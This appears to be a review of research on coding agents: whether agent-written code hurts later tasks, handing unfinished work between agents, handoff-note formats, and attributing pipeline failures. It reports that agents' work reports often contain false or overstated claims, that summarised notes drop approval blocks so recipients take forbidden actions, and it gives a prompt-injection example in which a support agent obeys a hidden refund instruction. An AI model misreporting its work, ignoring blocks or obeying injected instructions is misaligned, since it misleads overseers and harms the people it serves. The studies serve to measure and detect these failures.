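Borg works for CodeScene, and three of the other researchers were consultants at Equal Experts, which offers AI-accelerated software development. They disclosed these ties, and they registered their hypotheses and main measures in advance, which left them less room to choose a favourable result. The completion times also don't depend on CodeScene's score.

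### Why the results differ

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain found almost the same overall loss, about 5.5 points, but they disagree about inherited code that passes its tests. CodeThread found the loss even though all of its inherited code had passed. In SWE-Maintain, the loss on new tasks fell to about 1 point when the inherited code had passed. The trial by Borg and colleagues is too small to favour either result.

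#### Task size and models

Inherited code seems to matter more in larger tasks. In CodeThread, solutions to the SWE-bench Verified issues change 1.7 functions on average, and the loss across the four models was 3.8 points. Solutions to the SWE-Bench Pro issues change 10.7 functions on average, and the loss was 6.8 points. The tasks in SWE-Maintain are small, with developers typically changing 17 lines in one file. Its results for passing code are consistent with a loss of up to 3.8 points on the new task, so the two studies hardly conflict on tasks of similar size.

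The loss in CodeThread also varied by model, from nothing for GPT-5 to 9.6 points for GLM 4.7. GPT-5 may write code that is easier to extend, or it may be better at extending difficult code. CodeThread can't separate these explanations because each model built on its own code. SWE-Maintain used newer models, which might write better code, but they still lost 5.6 points overall.

Models may also have seen the projects' original code in training, together with the developers' solution to the next task. That solution fits the human version exactly, so remembering it would give that version an unfair advantage. Pan and colleagues point out that such an advantage should have appeared among their passing cases too, and it didn't. CodeThread uses older and better-known benchmarks, so memorization may have inflated its measured loss.

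#### Behaviour that the tests missed

Passing code was also probably more likely to have a hidden fault in CodeThread, where agents had to rewrite whole functions from a description, than in SWE-Maintain, where they mostly made small changes to existing functions. A function in an old project often contains special cases that developers added over the years. The description and tests may not cover all of them, so a rewrite could omit one and still pass. The small changes in SWE-Maintain left these special cases in place.

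If so, the two studies found much the same problem. Tests from the earlier task could detect many of the faults in the agent's work in SWE-Maintain, while some faults in CodeThread appeared only when the next task's tests ran. The dropped line endings and the function that accepted two lists are plain errors that didn't make the code harder to read or reorganise. This explanation fits the regression, but the faults that Patel and colleagues could trace account for only about two fifths of CodeThread's net loss.

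#### Selection of easier cases

Agents tend to write passing code when the task is easy. In SWE-Maintain, agents starting from the developers' code succeeded on 54.3% of the tasks in the passing group and 23.7% in the failing group, counting earlier tests. The comparison within each group is still fair because both runs cover the same tasks, but the finding of no measurable disadvantage applies only to the easier third of the cases. Agents might write code that is much harder to extend when a task is difficult, and most of that code would fail a test and end up in the failing group.

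CodeThread selects cases in a similar way. Patel and colleagues say that their filter keeps a large majority of issues, but their detailed results for SWE-bench Verified cover only 186 to 233 of the 441, depending on the model. Starting from human code, the success rate on the shared issues was 51.2%, close to the 54.3% in SWE-Maintain's passing group. Selection therefore probably doesn't explain why the two studies disagree, although it could lead both to underestimate the harm on hard tasks.

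#### Code that is harder to change

Unlike these experiments, *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) varies the structure of the code while keeping its behaviour the same. It uses six pairs of codebases, and the two versions in each pair differ in how many problems SonarQube finds. For three pairs, an agent made clean code worse by duplicating logic, adding unused code and merging small functions into larger ones. For the other three, an agent cleaned up messy code. In one pair, the clean version had 16 problems and the messy one had 855.

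They then wrote 33 tasks, most of which required work in the parts where the versions differed most, and ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten times on each version. Messy code didn't change the pass rate, but it slightly raised the effort the next agent needed. On clean code, the agent used 7–8% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often.

This is the best evidence that structure alone doesn't cause the loss in CodeThread, at least for an agent of this strength. Three of the pairs came from private code, which the model can't have memorised. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube and benefits from the finding that clean code costs less to work on, though not from the finding that the pass rate stayed the same. The result agrees with SlopCodeBench, where structural erosion barely predicted whether the next checkpoint would pass.

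Pan and colleagues found an even smaller difference in effort. When an agent solved the same task starting from each history, it typically used about 3% more tokens with its own history than with the developers', with an interval from 3% fewer to 8% more. Their agents' code probably differed much less from the developers' code than SonarSource's messy versions did from the clean ones.

#### Agents and people as recipients

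An agent can search a whole codebase in seconds and may have no trouble with a 240-line function. A person has to build up an understanding of the program gradually, so poor structure could hinder people far more than agents. The trial by Borg and colleagues found no sign of this, but people working with AI assistants had written the inherited code, and the application was small enough to learn in an afternoon.

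*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) tracked files in real projects and found that human developers made about 83% of the later changes to AI-generated files. The AI-generated files also changed less often than human-written ones. The code may have been good, but it may also be that few people used it or that developers avoided it because they didn't understand it. Counting changes can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody tested both kinds of file with the same next task.

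Pan and colleagues advise teams to protect future maintenance by keeping earlier tests passing, not by reviewing agents' code for style or structure. The advice on testing has good support, since rerunning every earlier test after each change will catch many of the faults that caused the loss in SWE-Maintain. The advice against relying on review goes further than the evidence, which comes from small tasks in mostly small Python projects, with agents as the only recipients. None of these experiments gave one agent's code to a different agent or asked a recipient to take over a task halfway through.

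### An experiment to separate the explanations

CodeThread's tasks would be a good starting point, because they supply a human version and a passing agent version of the same code. Researchers could add two more versions:

| Version | Behaviour | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Human's code | Original | Original |
| Agent's code | Agent's | Agent's |
| Agent's code with its behaviour corrected | Same as the human's | Agent's |
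| Agent's code with its structure cleaned up | Agent's | Cleaned up |

In the corrected version, someone would restore the human version's input checks, error handling and other behaviour, and change as little else as possible. If recipients then did as well as they do with the human's code, untested faults would be the main cause of the loss, and teams should focus on better tests. If cleaning up the structure removed the loss instead, teams would have reason to review how agents organise their code. If neither helped, memorised solutions would become a more likely explanation, which the researchers could check by repeating the experiment on private projects.

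Every version should go to several agents, including ones that didn't write it. This would show whether GPT-5 did well in CodeThread because of the code it wrote or because of how it handled the code it received. The tasks should range from one-line fixes to changes across many files, and each run should be repeated several times.

Such an experiment is feasible with agents. In CodeThread, the two versions led to different outcomes in about 18% of cases. At that rate, roughly 560 independent pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point drop in success rate. Testing with people would be much harder because a developer can't do the same task fresh twice. Each version would need its own group, and detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,500 developers per group. A more practical approach would be to run the experiment with agents first, find the kinds of task on which the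 versions differ most, and then give people new tasks of those kinds and record how long they take.

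## Transferring unfinished work between agents

The recipients in those experiments began a new task on finished code. Agents also take over tasks halfway through, for example when the first agent runs out of time or a user switches to a cheaper model. The recipient then has the files as the first agent left them, and perhaps some record of how they got that way.

Suppose the coding agent stops partway through the euro feature. It has changed two files and left a script called `try_rates.py` in the project. The recipient can't tell from the files whether the agent meant to replace the dollar code or add a separate path for euros, or whether the script is part of the solution or should be deleted. The recipient also can't tell which tests the agent ran, or whether it ran them before or after its last edit. The files contain no trace of the agent's first attempt, which rounded each item separately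 and produced receipts that didn't add up. The recipient can work out most of this by reading the code and running the tests, but the handoff then creates extra work, and the recipient may repeat the rounding mistake along the way.

### Interrupting an agent on purpose

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured this cost by stopping agents in the middle of their work. They took 75 of the longer problems in SWE-bench Verified, ones that should take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. An agent running Qwen3.6-27B, an openly downloadable model, worked on each problem. They saved a frozen copy of the repository at up to three points in each run:

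1. after the agent first edited the source code
2. after it first got a result from a test, build or style check following an edit
3. after its first edit in response to a failed check

All 75 runs reached the first two points and 31 reached the third, which gives 181 handoff points. The researchers used a fixed rule to pick the points from the agent's log, so they couldn't favour moments when the agent was close to a solution.

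Every recipient got the original problem and the frozen repository. What else it got varied:

| Context | What the recipient also received | Median length of first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Repository only | Nothing | 7,200 characters |
| Raw trace | The log of commands, results and edits up to that point | 87,000 characters |
| Summary notes | A free-form account written by the producer's model | 9,800 characters |
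| Structured notes | A record with fixed fields | 10,000 characters |

The three recipients were the same Qwen model, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 (24 billion parameters). Combining 181 points, four contexts and three recipients gave 2,172 runs. The prompt told recipients to treat any notes as history and to verify important claims against the repository.

#### Effort and solved tasks

An agent event is one action by the model or one result from a tool. Prompt tokens are everything the model reads during the takeover, counted again each time the software resends it. Changes from the repository-only runs are in brackets.

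| Recipient and context | Median events | Median prompt tokens | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, repository only | 99 | 1.63M | 46.4% |
| Qwen, raw trace | 41 (−59%) | 811k (−50%) | 52.5% |
| Qwen, summary notes | 53 (−46%) | 602k (−63%) | 51.4% |
| Qwen, structured notes | 55 (−44%) | 660k (−60%) | 50.8% |
| Gemma, repository only | 49 | 738k | 42.5% |
| Gemma, raw trace | 21 (−57%) | 300k (−59%) | 49.2% |
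| Gemma, summary notes | 33 (−33%) | 319k (−57%) | 44.2% |
| Gemma, structured notes | 39 (−20%) | 317k (−57%) | 43.6% |
| Devstral, repository only | 175 | 3.94M | 34.3% |
| Devstral, raw trace | 73 (−58%) | 1.66M (−58%) | 49.2% |
| Devstral, summary notes | 123 (−30%) | 2.30M (−42%) | 43.6% |
| Devstral, structured notes | 125 (−29%) | 2.30M (−42%) | 44.8% |

Giving the recipient any kind of context cut median events by 20–59% and prompt tokens by 42–63%. Including the raw trace made the first prompt about twelve times as long, but the recipient then explored so much less that it still read less in total.

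The share of solved tasks also rose in all nine comparisons, by 1.1 to 14.9 percentage points, but the increase was clear only for Devstral. For Qwen and Gemma, the gains from notes were small enough to be due to chance. Their gains from the raw trace have p-values of about 0.03, which is weak evidence given nine comparisons without correction.

Much of Devstral's gain came from leaving finished work alone. At 61 of the 181 points, the code already passed the official tests, so the recipient only had to avoid breaking it. Devstral kept the code passing 77% of the time with the repository alone and 98.4% of the time with summary notes. This difference accounts for 13 of the 17 extra tasks it solved with those notes. At the 110 points where the code still needed work but had broken nothing, summary notes raised its success rate only from 13.6% to 16.4%. No recipient completed more than 28.2%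 of these tasks, whatever context it received.

#### Why the saving and its interval disagree

The percentages in the table compare one median with another. KC and Budathoki also paired each run with the repository-only run from the same handoff point and gave a 95% interval for the percentage change in events within each pair. For Qwen with the raw trace, the median fell by 59%, but the interval for the paired reductions is 42% to 50%.

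This isn't a mistake, because the two figures are different statistics. Suppose there were only three handoffs:

| Handoff | Events, repository only | Events, raw trace | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 30 | −25% |
| Second | 100 | 40 | −60% |
| Third | 200 | 180 | −10% |
| Median of the column | 100 | 40 | −25% |

The median number of events falls by 60%, from 100 to 40, but the median reduction per handoff is only 25% (the mean is 32%). In the study, all nine changes in medians show a larger saving than the upper end of their matched intervals. For Gemma with structured notes, the change in medians is 20%, while the matched interval is 1–18%. A team that wants to know how much shorter a given takeover will be should use the matched figures.

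Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats handoff points as independent when up to three come from the same producer's run. Still, the saving seems to be real. KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the Qwen handoffs three times each and found similar cuts. They also ran all three models as producers, and the raw trace reduced median events in every pairing.

### What goes into a structured note

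The structured notes have 14 fields. A program fills in half of them from the log and the saved files, and a language model writes the rest.

| Filled in by a program | Written by a model |
|---|---|
| State of changes to the repository | Understanding of the problem |
| Changed source files | Work completed |
| Other files left behind | Evidence observed |
| Outcome of checks after the latest edit | Failures and error messages |
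| Latest check command | Remaining uncertainty |
| Evidence from the latest check | What to undo if necessary |
| Status, such as "needs completion" | Recommended next action |

A short note for the euro feature might look like this:

```text
Changed source files: payments/convert.py, payments/checkout.py
Other files left behind: try_rates.py
Latest check: pytest tests/test_payments.py -q
Result after latest edit: 14 passed, 1 failed (test_refund_eur)
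Status: needs completion

Problem: charge customers in euros as well as dollars.
Done: checkout converts the order total and charges it in euros.
Failures: rounding each item separately made receipts disagree
  with the total. Refunds still use the dollar amount.
Uncertain: should a refund use today's rate or the original one?
Undo: delete try_rates.py, which the shop does not use.
Next: settle the refund rate, fix refund(), rerun the tests.
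```

Copying the check command and its result from the log prevents the model from misreporting them. But fixed fields can leave out a useful clue. On one pytest problem, Qwen succeeded with the raw trace or the summary but failed with the structured note, which didn't make clear whether the tests had passed. On one Sphinx problem only the structured note worked, and on another only the raw trace did. Each result comes from a single run, so luck may explain some of the differences.

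The status field in the note may have given recipients a hint that a real producer wouldn't be able to give. KC and Budathoki use the same labels for whether the frozen code passes the official tests, so the label in the note may have come from those tests, whose results a real producer wouldn't know. Any such hint can't have helped much, since recipients did about as well with summary notes, which drew only on what the producer had seen.

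The token counts exclude the tokens used to write the notes, but this probably matters little. The writer has to read a log of roughly 20,000 tokens, while the notes reduce the median token count for a Qwen recipient by about a million.

#### Notes based on earlier notes

A long task may pass through many agents, each updating the previous agent's note. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. The rules of each world fit into 300 characters, and agents that received them nearly always did well.

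In a chain of eight agents, each played once and left the next a 300-character note based on its own attempt and the note it had inherited. For comparison, a single agent played eight times and remembered everything. All six models learned less in the chain. Its eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after two and a half to four attempts.

Liu then let each writer read the full record of earlier attempts, but the next player still got only 300 characters. This recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models, in the ten worlds where each had lost the most. Over all 56 worlds, a fairer sample, it recovered about 61% for the one model tested on them all. Asking writers for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open made no real difference.

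Liu's explanation is that some rules take several attempts to work out. Until then they exist only as scattered observations, and a writer who doesn't know that an observation matters will leave it out, even with a better template. For the euro feature, the team should keep the whole log and have each agent write its note from the log, even if the next agent reads only the note. Handoffs in real projects may lose less information than they did in these artificial worlds, because the code itself preserves much of the earlier work.

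### HSC-Bench: finding evidence and continuing correctly

An agent that takes over unfinished work has to find the relevant information and then act on it. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) introduced HSC-Bench, which tests these two abilities separately with 1,039 tasks.

In the 300 evidence-recovery tasks, a GPT-5 agent has taken its first ten actions on a real coding problem. The recipient must name the files and lines that matter. Its score is

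$F_1 = \dfrac{2PR}{P + R}$

where $P$ is the share of the named lines that are relevant and $R$ is the share of the relevant lines that it named.

The other 739 tasks are synthetic and test whether the recipient continues correctly. In 205 of them, a user's earlier choices must still apply after later changes to a conversation. Another 386 involve orders in a simulated shop. If the producer has already updated the delivery address, for example, the recipient should report the update without making it again. The remaining 148 require a progress report on half-finished coding work. Each task has between 8 and 17 yes-or-no criteria.

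Six models did every task with each of two kinds of context, which had the same number of tokens. One was the most recent part of the transcript, word for word. The other was structured state, in which GPT-4.1 had organised the facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work from the whole history. Each cell shows the figure for the transcript first, then the figure for structured state.

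| Recipient | Evidence, line F1 | Continuation, mean score | Continuation, all criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.075 → 0.229 | 89.73 → 92.76 | 44.7% → 52.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.121 → 0.263 | 87.19 → 91.05 | 41.1% → 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.033 → 0.189 | 85.29 → 89.54 | 35.0% → 47.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.089 → 0.250 | 86.71 → 89.84 | 36.7% → 47.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.147 → 0.261 | 77.96 → 85.83 | 30.7% → 42.9% |
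| Kimi K2 | 0.031 → 0.192 | 82.78 → 79.45 | 27.5% → 36.5% |

Structured state helped every recipient find evidence, mainly because the recent transcript often no longer contained it. When the producer had come across a relevant file, structured state kept its path 93% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for the transcript. A simple program that copied file paths from the structured state identified files about as well as the six models did, but it was much worse at identifying lines.

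Finding evidence and continuing correctly seem to be different skills. With structured state, Gemini came a close second on evidence but fifth on continuation, while GPT-5.4 was fourth on evidence but first on continuation.

#### Kimi K2's two scores

With structured state, Kimi K2's mean continuation score fell by 3.3 points, but it met every criterion on 67 more tasks. If $s_i$ is the share of criteria met on task $i$, the two measures over $N$ tasks are

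$\bar{s} = \dfrac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i \qquad \hat{p} = \dfrac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i = 1]$

The mean can fall while the pass rate rises, because the mean counts every criterion and the pass rate counts only perfect results. Suppose a recipient meets 9 of 10 criteria on one task and 8 of 10 on another, and a new format changes these scores to 10 and 3. The mean falls from 85% to 65%, but the pass rate rises from zero to 50%. Kimi K2's losses were mostly in the shop tasks, where its mean fell by 9.4 points, while its mean on conversations rose by 6.1.

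The pass rate is the better guide if any error makes the result useless. The mean is better if someone will repair partial work, although it gives equal weight to a repeated address update and a badly formatted field.

The gains in pass rate also depend on what the benchmark checks. When Li and colleagues also required the recipient to give the correct order status in another field, Claude's gain of 9.1 points became a loss of 9.9, and four other models' gains also became losses. Only one of the five losses is statistically significant, but GPT-5.4 was the only model that still gained. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that structured state helps recipients find things, but weak evidence that it helps them finish a task without error.

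#### How the synthetic tasks may favour one side

GPT-5.4 drafted the continuation tasks and helped screen them, so it may have ranked first among the recipients partly because it was familiar with the tasks. The screening also removed tasks on which a short recent transcript did too well, which biases the comparison towards structured state. For the progress reports, the model that prepared the structured state received the names of the required fields, which gave structured state another advantage over the transcript.

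In these tasks, every recipient did better with the full history than with structured state. GPT-5.4, for example, met all criteria on 57.9% of tasks. But a clear record doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. On 19 shop tasks, both kinds of context stated plainly that the address update was complete, but recipients with structured state repeated it in 2 of 114 runs, both on the same task.

### A handoff score belongs to a pair

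If the best format differs between recipients, any ranking of handoff notes has to specify who will read them. In HSC-Bench, structured state improved the continuation score for at least one of the six recipients on 536 tasks, but for all six on only 48. The gap is partly due to recipients that already met every criterion with the transcript and so couldn't improve, as GPT-5.4 did on about 330 of the 739 tasks.

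Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues provide better evidence in *The Handoff Tax* (2026). They ran commercial models 58,000 times on SWE-bench Verified. They paired a cheap model with a stronger one from the same company and switched between them partway through a task. The recipient always kept the edited files. The table shows how often the recipient solved the task with and without the producer's history.

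| Producer and recipient | Full history | No history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 81.0% | 75.4% |

Dropping the history helped the stronger recipients and hurt the weaker ones. KC and Budathoki could easily have missed this reversal, because their models were all small and similar in size. Their finding that a raw trace saves effort may not hold when a strong model takes over from a weak one.

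Sometimes the best choice is to discard the unfinished work. Handing Haiku's full history and files to Opus cost an average of $1.61 per task. When Opus started again from the original code instead, it solved 79.2% of the tasks at an average cost of $0.90, including the money already spent on Haiku.

A recipient may do worse with a weaker model's history because it copies that model's habits. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, swapped models between the sessions of longer tasks, such as a series of related purchases. A small Qwen model usually searched the shop with short queries, but in one case it wrote more detailed queries after inheriting a larger model's history, and bought the right item. Both models' histories recorded the same correct purchases, so the benefit probably came from the larger model's example. After inheriting the small model's history, the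 larger model less often mentioned its budget or checked its work. Passing on the full history worked best when a stronger model handed over to a weaker one, while a summary worked best in the other direction.

Wording and layout matter more for weak models. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed a brief of twelve facts through six transfers in five formats, including plain prose and JSON. A strong model preserved at least 97% of the facts in every format. A model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved 61% to 82%, depending on the format.

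#### Estimating pairs without testing them all

Testing every pair quickly becomes expensive, since nine models make 72 ordered pairs. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested all 72 by having one model take over the last turn of another's conversation. They compared each recipient's score with its score when it had written the whole conversation itself, and modelled the difference as

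$\Delta_{A \to B} = \mu + \alpha_A + \beta_B + \epsilon_{AB}$

Here $\mu$ is the average effect of switching, $\alpha_A$ is the influence of producer $A$, $\beta_B$ is how recipient $B$ responds to other models' work, and $\epsilon_{AB}$ is the effect specific to that pair. The producer and recipient terms explained 70% of the variation on questions about a passage and 74% on an instruction-following test. A team could therefore test some pairs and roughly predict the results for the others.

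The predictions may not hold for a different kind of work. Producers' influence was moderately consistent between the two benchmarks (a correlation of about 0.6), but recipients' responses were much less so (about 0.2). A team that switches to a new kind of task should therefore test its recipients again. Anyone publishing a handoff score should also name the producer, recipient, format and type of task, because which format looks best may depend on the other three.

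### When the note is wrong

These comparisons mostly measure how much a note helps. A note can also mislead, and format validation won't detect a false statement in the right field. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents gave to real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted when challenged, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported that it was done. But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update still had conflicts.

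Later recipients may have no way to notice such an error. In a test with the weak model, Zeng replaced one person's name in the brief after the third transfer. Nothing else in the brief contradicted the wrong name, and it was still there after the sixth transfer in 83–100% of chains. A false claim that the tests pass can do more damage, because it hides an inherited failure. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found that coding agents failed about twice as often on requests that built on a mistake nobody had noticed.

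Notes can also soften restrictions, as in the earlier example of the blocked data export. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* found that after several rounds of summarising, 97% of notes no longer presented a missing approval or similar block as binding. In a separate test, adding a plain label with an instruction to stop reduced the recipient's rate of forbidden actions from 81% to zero, so a structured note should probably have a field for actions that are not yet allowed.

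A team can check a note against the log before passing it on. Yang and colleagues built a checker from GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the agent's recorded actions. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. For the euro feature, the recipient could also quickly check whether 14 tests still pass by rerunning the test command in the note. Verifying that the shop doesn't use `try_rates.py` would be harder, since a scheduled job outside the repository might run it.

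## Tracing a failed result to the stage responsible

If nobody catches a false statement in a handoff note, the result may go wrong several stages later. Failure attribution means identifying the stage and step responsible for a failed final result. A team needs to do this before it can repair the pipeline, because new instructions for a research agent won't help much if the problem is a verifier that approves everything.

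Most definitions use a counterfactual test of whether correcting a step would have made the run succeed. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tilde{\tau}^{(i)}$ be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step $i$. In a failed run, step $i$ is a decisive error if $Z(\tilde{\tau}^{(i)}) = 0$. Several steps in one run can meet this condition, so choosing one requires a further rule.

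### One failure under four rules

Suppose the online shop wants a help page about euro refunds, and three agents produce it:

1. A researcher reports that euro refunds arrive within two days. The bank's documentation says ten.
2. A verifier, whose job is to check every claim against its source, approves the figure.
3. A writer puts the figure on the help page.

The page goes live and customers complain. The researcher could have reported ten days, the verifier could have rejected the figure, and the writer could have looked it up, so correcting any one of the three steps would have prevented the failure.

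#### The earliest decisive error

Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed multi-agent runs from 2025, assigns responsibility to the earliest decisive error. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the rule as

$i^* = \min\{i : Z(\tilde{\tau}^{(i)}) = 0\}$

The responsible agent is whichever one acted at step $i^*$, which here is the researcher.

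This rule shows where the false figure entered the pipeline, but it depends on what counts as correcting a step. If a planner had gone first, it could have told the researcher to read the bank's page, which would also have prevented the failure. Without some limit, the blame would fall on the first step of almost any run. Liao and colleagues therefore consider only minimal repairs, and they use extra principles to separate a plan's author from the agent that carried it out.

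#### The missed duty to catch an error

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for TraceElephant, its benchmark of 220 failed runs. An early mistake counts as recoverable if a later agent has the job of catching it, and the decisive step is the one where that agent fails to catch it. Under this rule, the verifier is responsible for the failed help page.

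This makes sense for a team that added a verifier because researchers make mistakes. But the answer depends on each agent's assigned job as well as on what happened. If the verifier's instructions had covered only spelling, the researcher would be responsible, even if every agent had written the same words. The benchmark's formal definition is also looser than the rule. It picks the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. Taken literally, this would be the writer's step, since the writer could still have looked up the figure.

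#### The last step whose redoing helps

The software in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) returns to a step, has the same agent take it again, and lets the run continue from there. It doesn't try to determine what a correct action would have been. Because agents are partly random, it replays the step many times and measures how often the run still fails. The responsible step is the latest one where a redo still measurably changes the failure rate.

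If the writer always copies approved figures, rerunning its step changes nothing, and the verifier is responsible. But if the writer also has the bank's page and uses the correct figure in one rerun out of five, the writer is responsible, even though it rarely catches the error.

Picking the latest step can make sense even when an earlier one has a larger effect, because the size of the effect can't show which step mattered. Suppose that, on a fresh attempt, the researcher gets the figure wrong 30% of the time and the verifier misses a wrong figure 30% of the time. Redoing the verifier's step lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 30%. Redoing the researcher's step lowers it to 9% (0.3 × 0.3), because the verifier's step then runs again too. Redoing an irrelevant step before both of them, such as tidying up the request, would also seem to lower it to 9%, because both would run again.

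The rule works best when one step commits the run to failure and the rest follow mechanically. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The support agent decides to obey and then calls the refund tool. Redoing the tool call wouldn't help, so the rule correctly points to the decision. The rule is less reliable when a late step has a small effect. If each rerun of the writer's step has a 20% chance of fixing the page, ten reruns will all fail about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$), and the blame would then move back to the verifier.

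### Sharing the blame with Shapley values

The false figure reached the help page only because two agents went wrong, so naming just one leaves out part of the cause. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) similarly objects that methods that change one step at a time can't capture errors that jointly cause a failure.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint result among its contributors. Let $v(S)$ be the chance of failure if the team keeps the steps in $S$ as they were in the failed run and redoes the others. Assume for now that the writer always copies what it receives.

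| Kept from the failed run | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| The researcher's figure | 0.3 |
| The verifier's approval | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

The researcher's contribution depends on the order in which the team puts the bad steps back. If the researcher's step goes first, the chance of failure rises from 0.09 to 0.3. If it goes second, the chance rises from 0.3 to 1. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

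$\phi_{\text{researcher}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\right] = 0.455$

The verifier's share is the same by symmetry. The two shares add up to 0.91, the difference between the failed run (1) and a fresh attempt at both steps (0.09).

Single-step effects don't add up in this way. Redoing either step while keeping the other bad lowers the chance of failure by 0.7, so the two effects sum to 1.4. Shah's run-forward method gives 0.91 for the researcher and 0.7 for the verifier, a total of 1.61. Measuring each step while redoing the other gives only 0.21 per step, so the total of 0.42 is too low.

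Shah tested the method on a simulated run with the same probabilities. The two bad steps received 0.44 and 0.45, an irrelevant third step received almost nothing, and the total was 0.909. For a long run, the software has to sample orders at random, because even 20 steps can be kept or redone in about a million combinations.

The table below gives the answers for the help page under all four rules.

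| Rule | Writer always copies | Writer uses the correct figure one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | Researcher | Researcher |
| Missed duty | Verifier | Verifier |
| Last step whose redoing helps | Verifier | Writer |
| Shapley value | Researcher 0.455, verifier 0.455, writer 0 | Researcher 0.42, verifier 0.42, writer 0.09 |

I would not read these as competing estimates of one hidden fact.

 

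The earliest error shows where the false figure came from, the missed duty shows which safeguard failed, and the last useful step shows how late someone could still have intervened. Shapley values suit a team that has to divide responsibility among stages, for example to reward them in training.

#### Faults that happen every time

Redoing a step with the same agent can reveal a chance error, but not one the agent makes every time. Suppose the researcher relies on an outdated page and reports two days on every attempt. Redoing its step changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0 and the verifier gets the entire remaining 0.7, even though replacing the outdated page would fix the problem permanently. Shah's software can also force a particular action or switch to another model from a chosen step onward, and a team that suspects a repeated error should use one of these options instead.

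Keeping some steps while redoing others can also produce a log that makes no sense. If the researcher now reports ten days but the team keeps the verifier's old approval, the verifier appears to confirm a two-day figure that nobody has mentioned. The writer may then respond in a way it never would in a real run.

### Checking the stages in order

A simpler method is to test each stage in turn and assign the failure to the first one that doesn't pass. *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark where agents answer questions by calling tools and searching documents. It first reruns the agent's tool calls and checks whether the results contain all the necessary information. If so, a language model judges whether the final answer is correct and follows from those results. For questions that restrict sources, a program also checks that the agent didn't use a forbidden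 one.

For the help page, the research stage would fail first, so this method identifies the same stage as the earliest-error rule. It doesn't require rerunning the whole pipeline, but it never tests whether fixing the first fault would have made the run succeed. If the verifier had corrected the figure, a check after the research stage would still have recorded a failure, even though the page was right.

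Stopping at the first fault also hides later ones. Suppose 40 of 100 runs retrieve the wrong information, and an unrelated fault makes the agent misread its results in a quarter of all runs. Of the 60 runs with correct retrieval, 15 fail because the agent misreads the results, which leaves 45 successes. Perfect retrieval would raise this to 75, rather than the 85 a team might expect, because the agent would still misread the results in ten of the 40 repaired runs.

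Each check also needs a correct intermediate result to compare against, and most pipelines don't have one. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have a language model write acceptance criteria for each part of the task. Their system then works backwards from the failure and ignores errors that a later step corrected.

They also have a rule for assigning responsibility when a planner and the agent that carries out its plan keep going in circles. The planner is responsible if it repeats the same command despite the errors, and the other agent is responsible if it still fails when the planner tries new approaches. The rule doesn't settle cases without a loop. In one of their examples, the agents ignored a requirement that a place be within a five-minute walk, and it was unclear whether the directing agent had failed to pass this on properly or the browsing agent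 had overlooked it.

### How often models find the right step

In 2025, the best method on Who&When correctly identified the step responsible for a failure only about 14% of the time. Later methods do much better. The table gives accuracy on the benchmark's two parts, as reported by Liao and colleagues in October 2026. The 58 hand-crafted runs come from a fixed team of agents, and the other 126 from teams that a program assembled for each task. None of the methods was given the correct answer to the task.

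| Method | Hand-crafted, agent | Hand-crafted, step | Program-assembled, agent | Program-assembled, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o reads the whole log | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o did worse than random guessing at finding the step responsible for the failure in the program-assembled runs, which are short enough that guessing works fairly well. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that a method can also score higher by knowing where in a run the labelled step usually falls, and reports accuracy as the improvement over a guess based on position alone.

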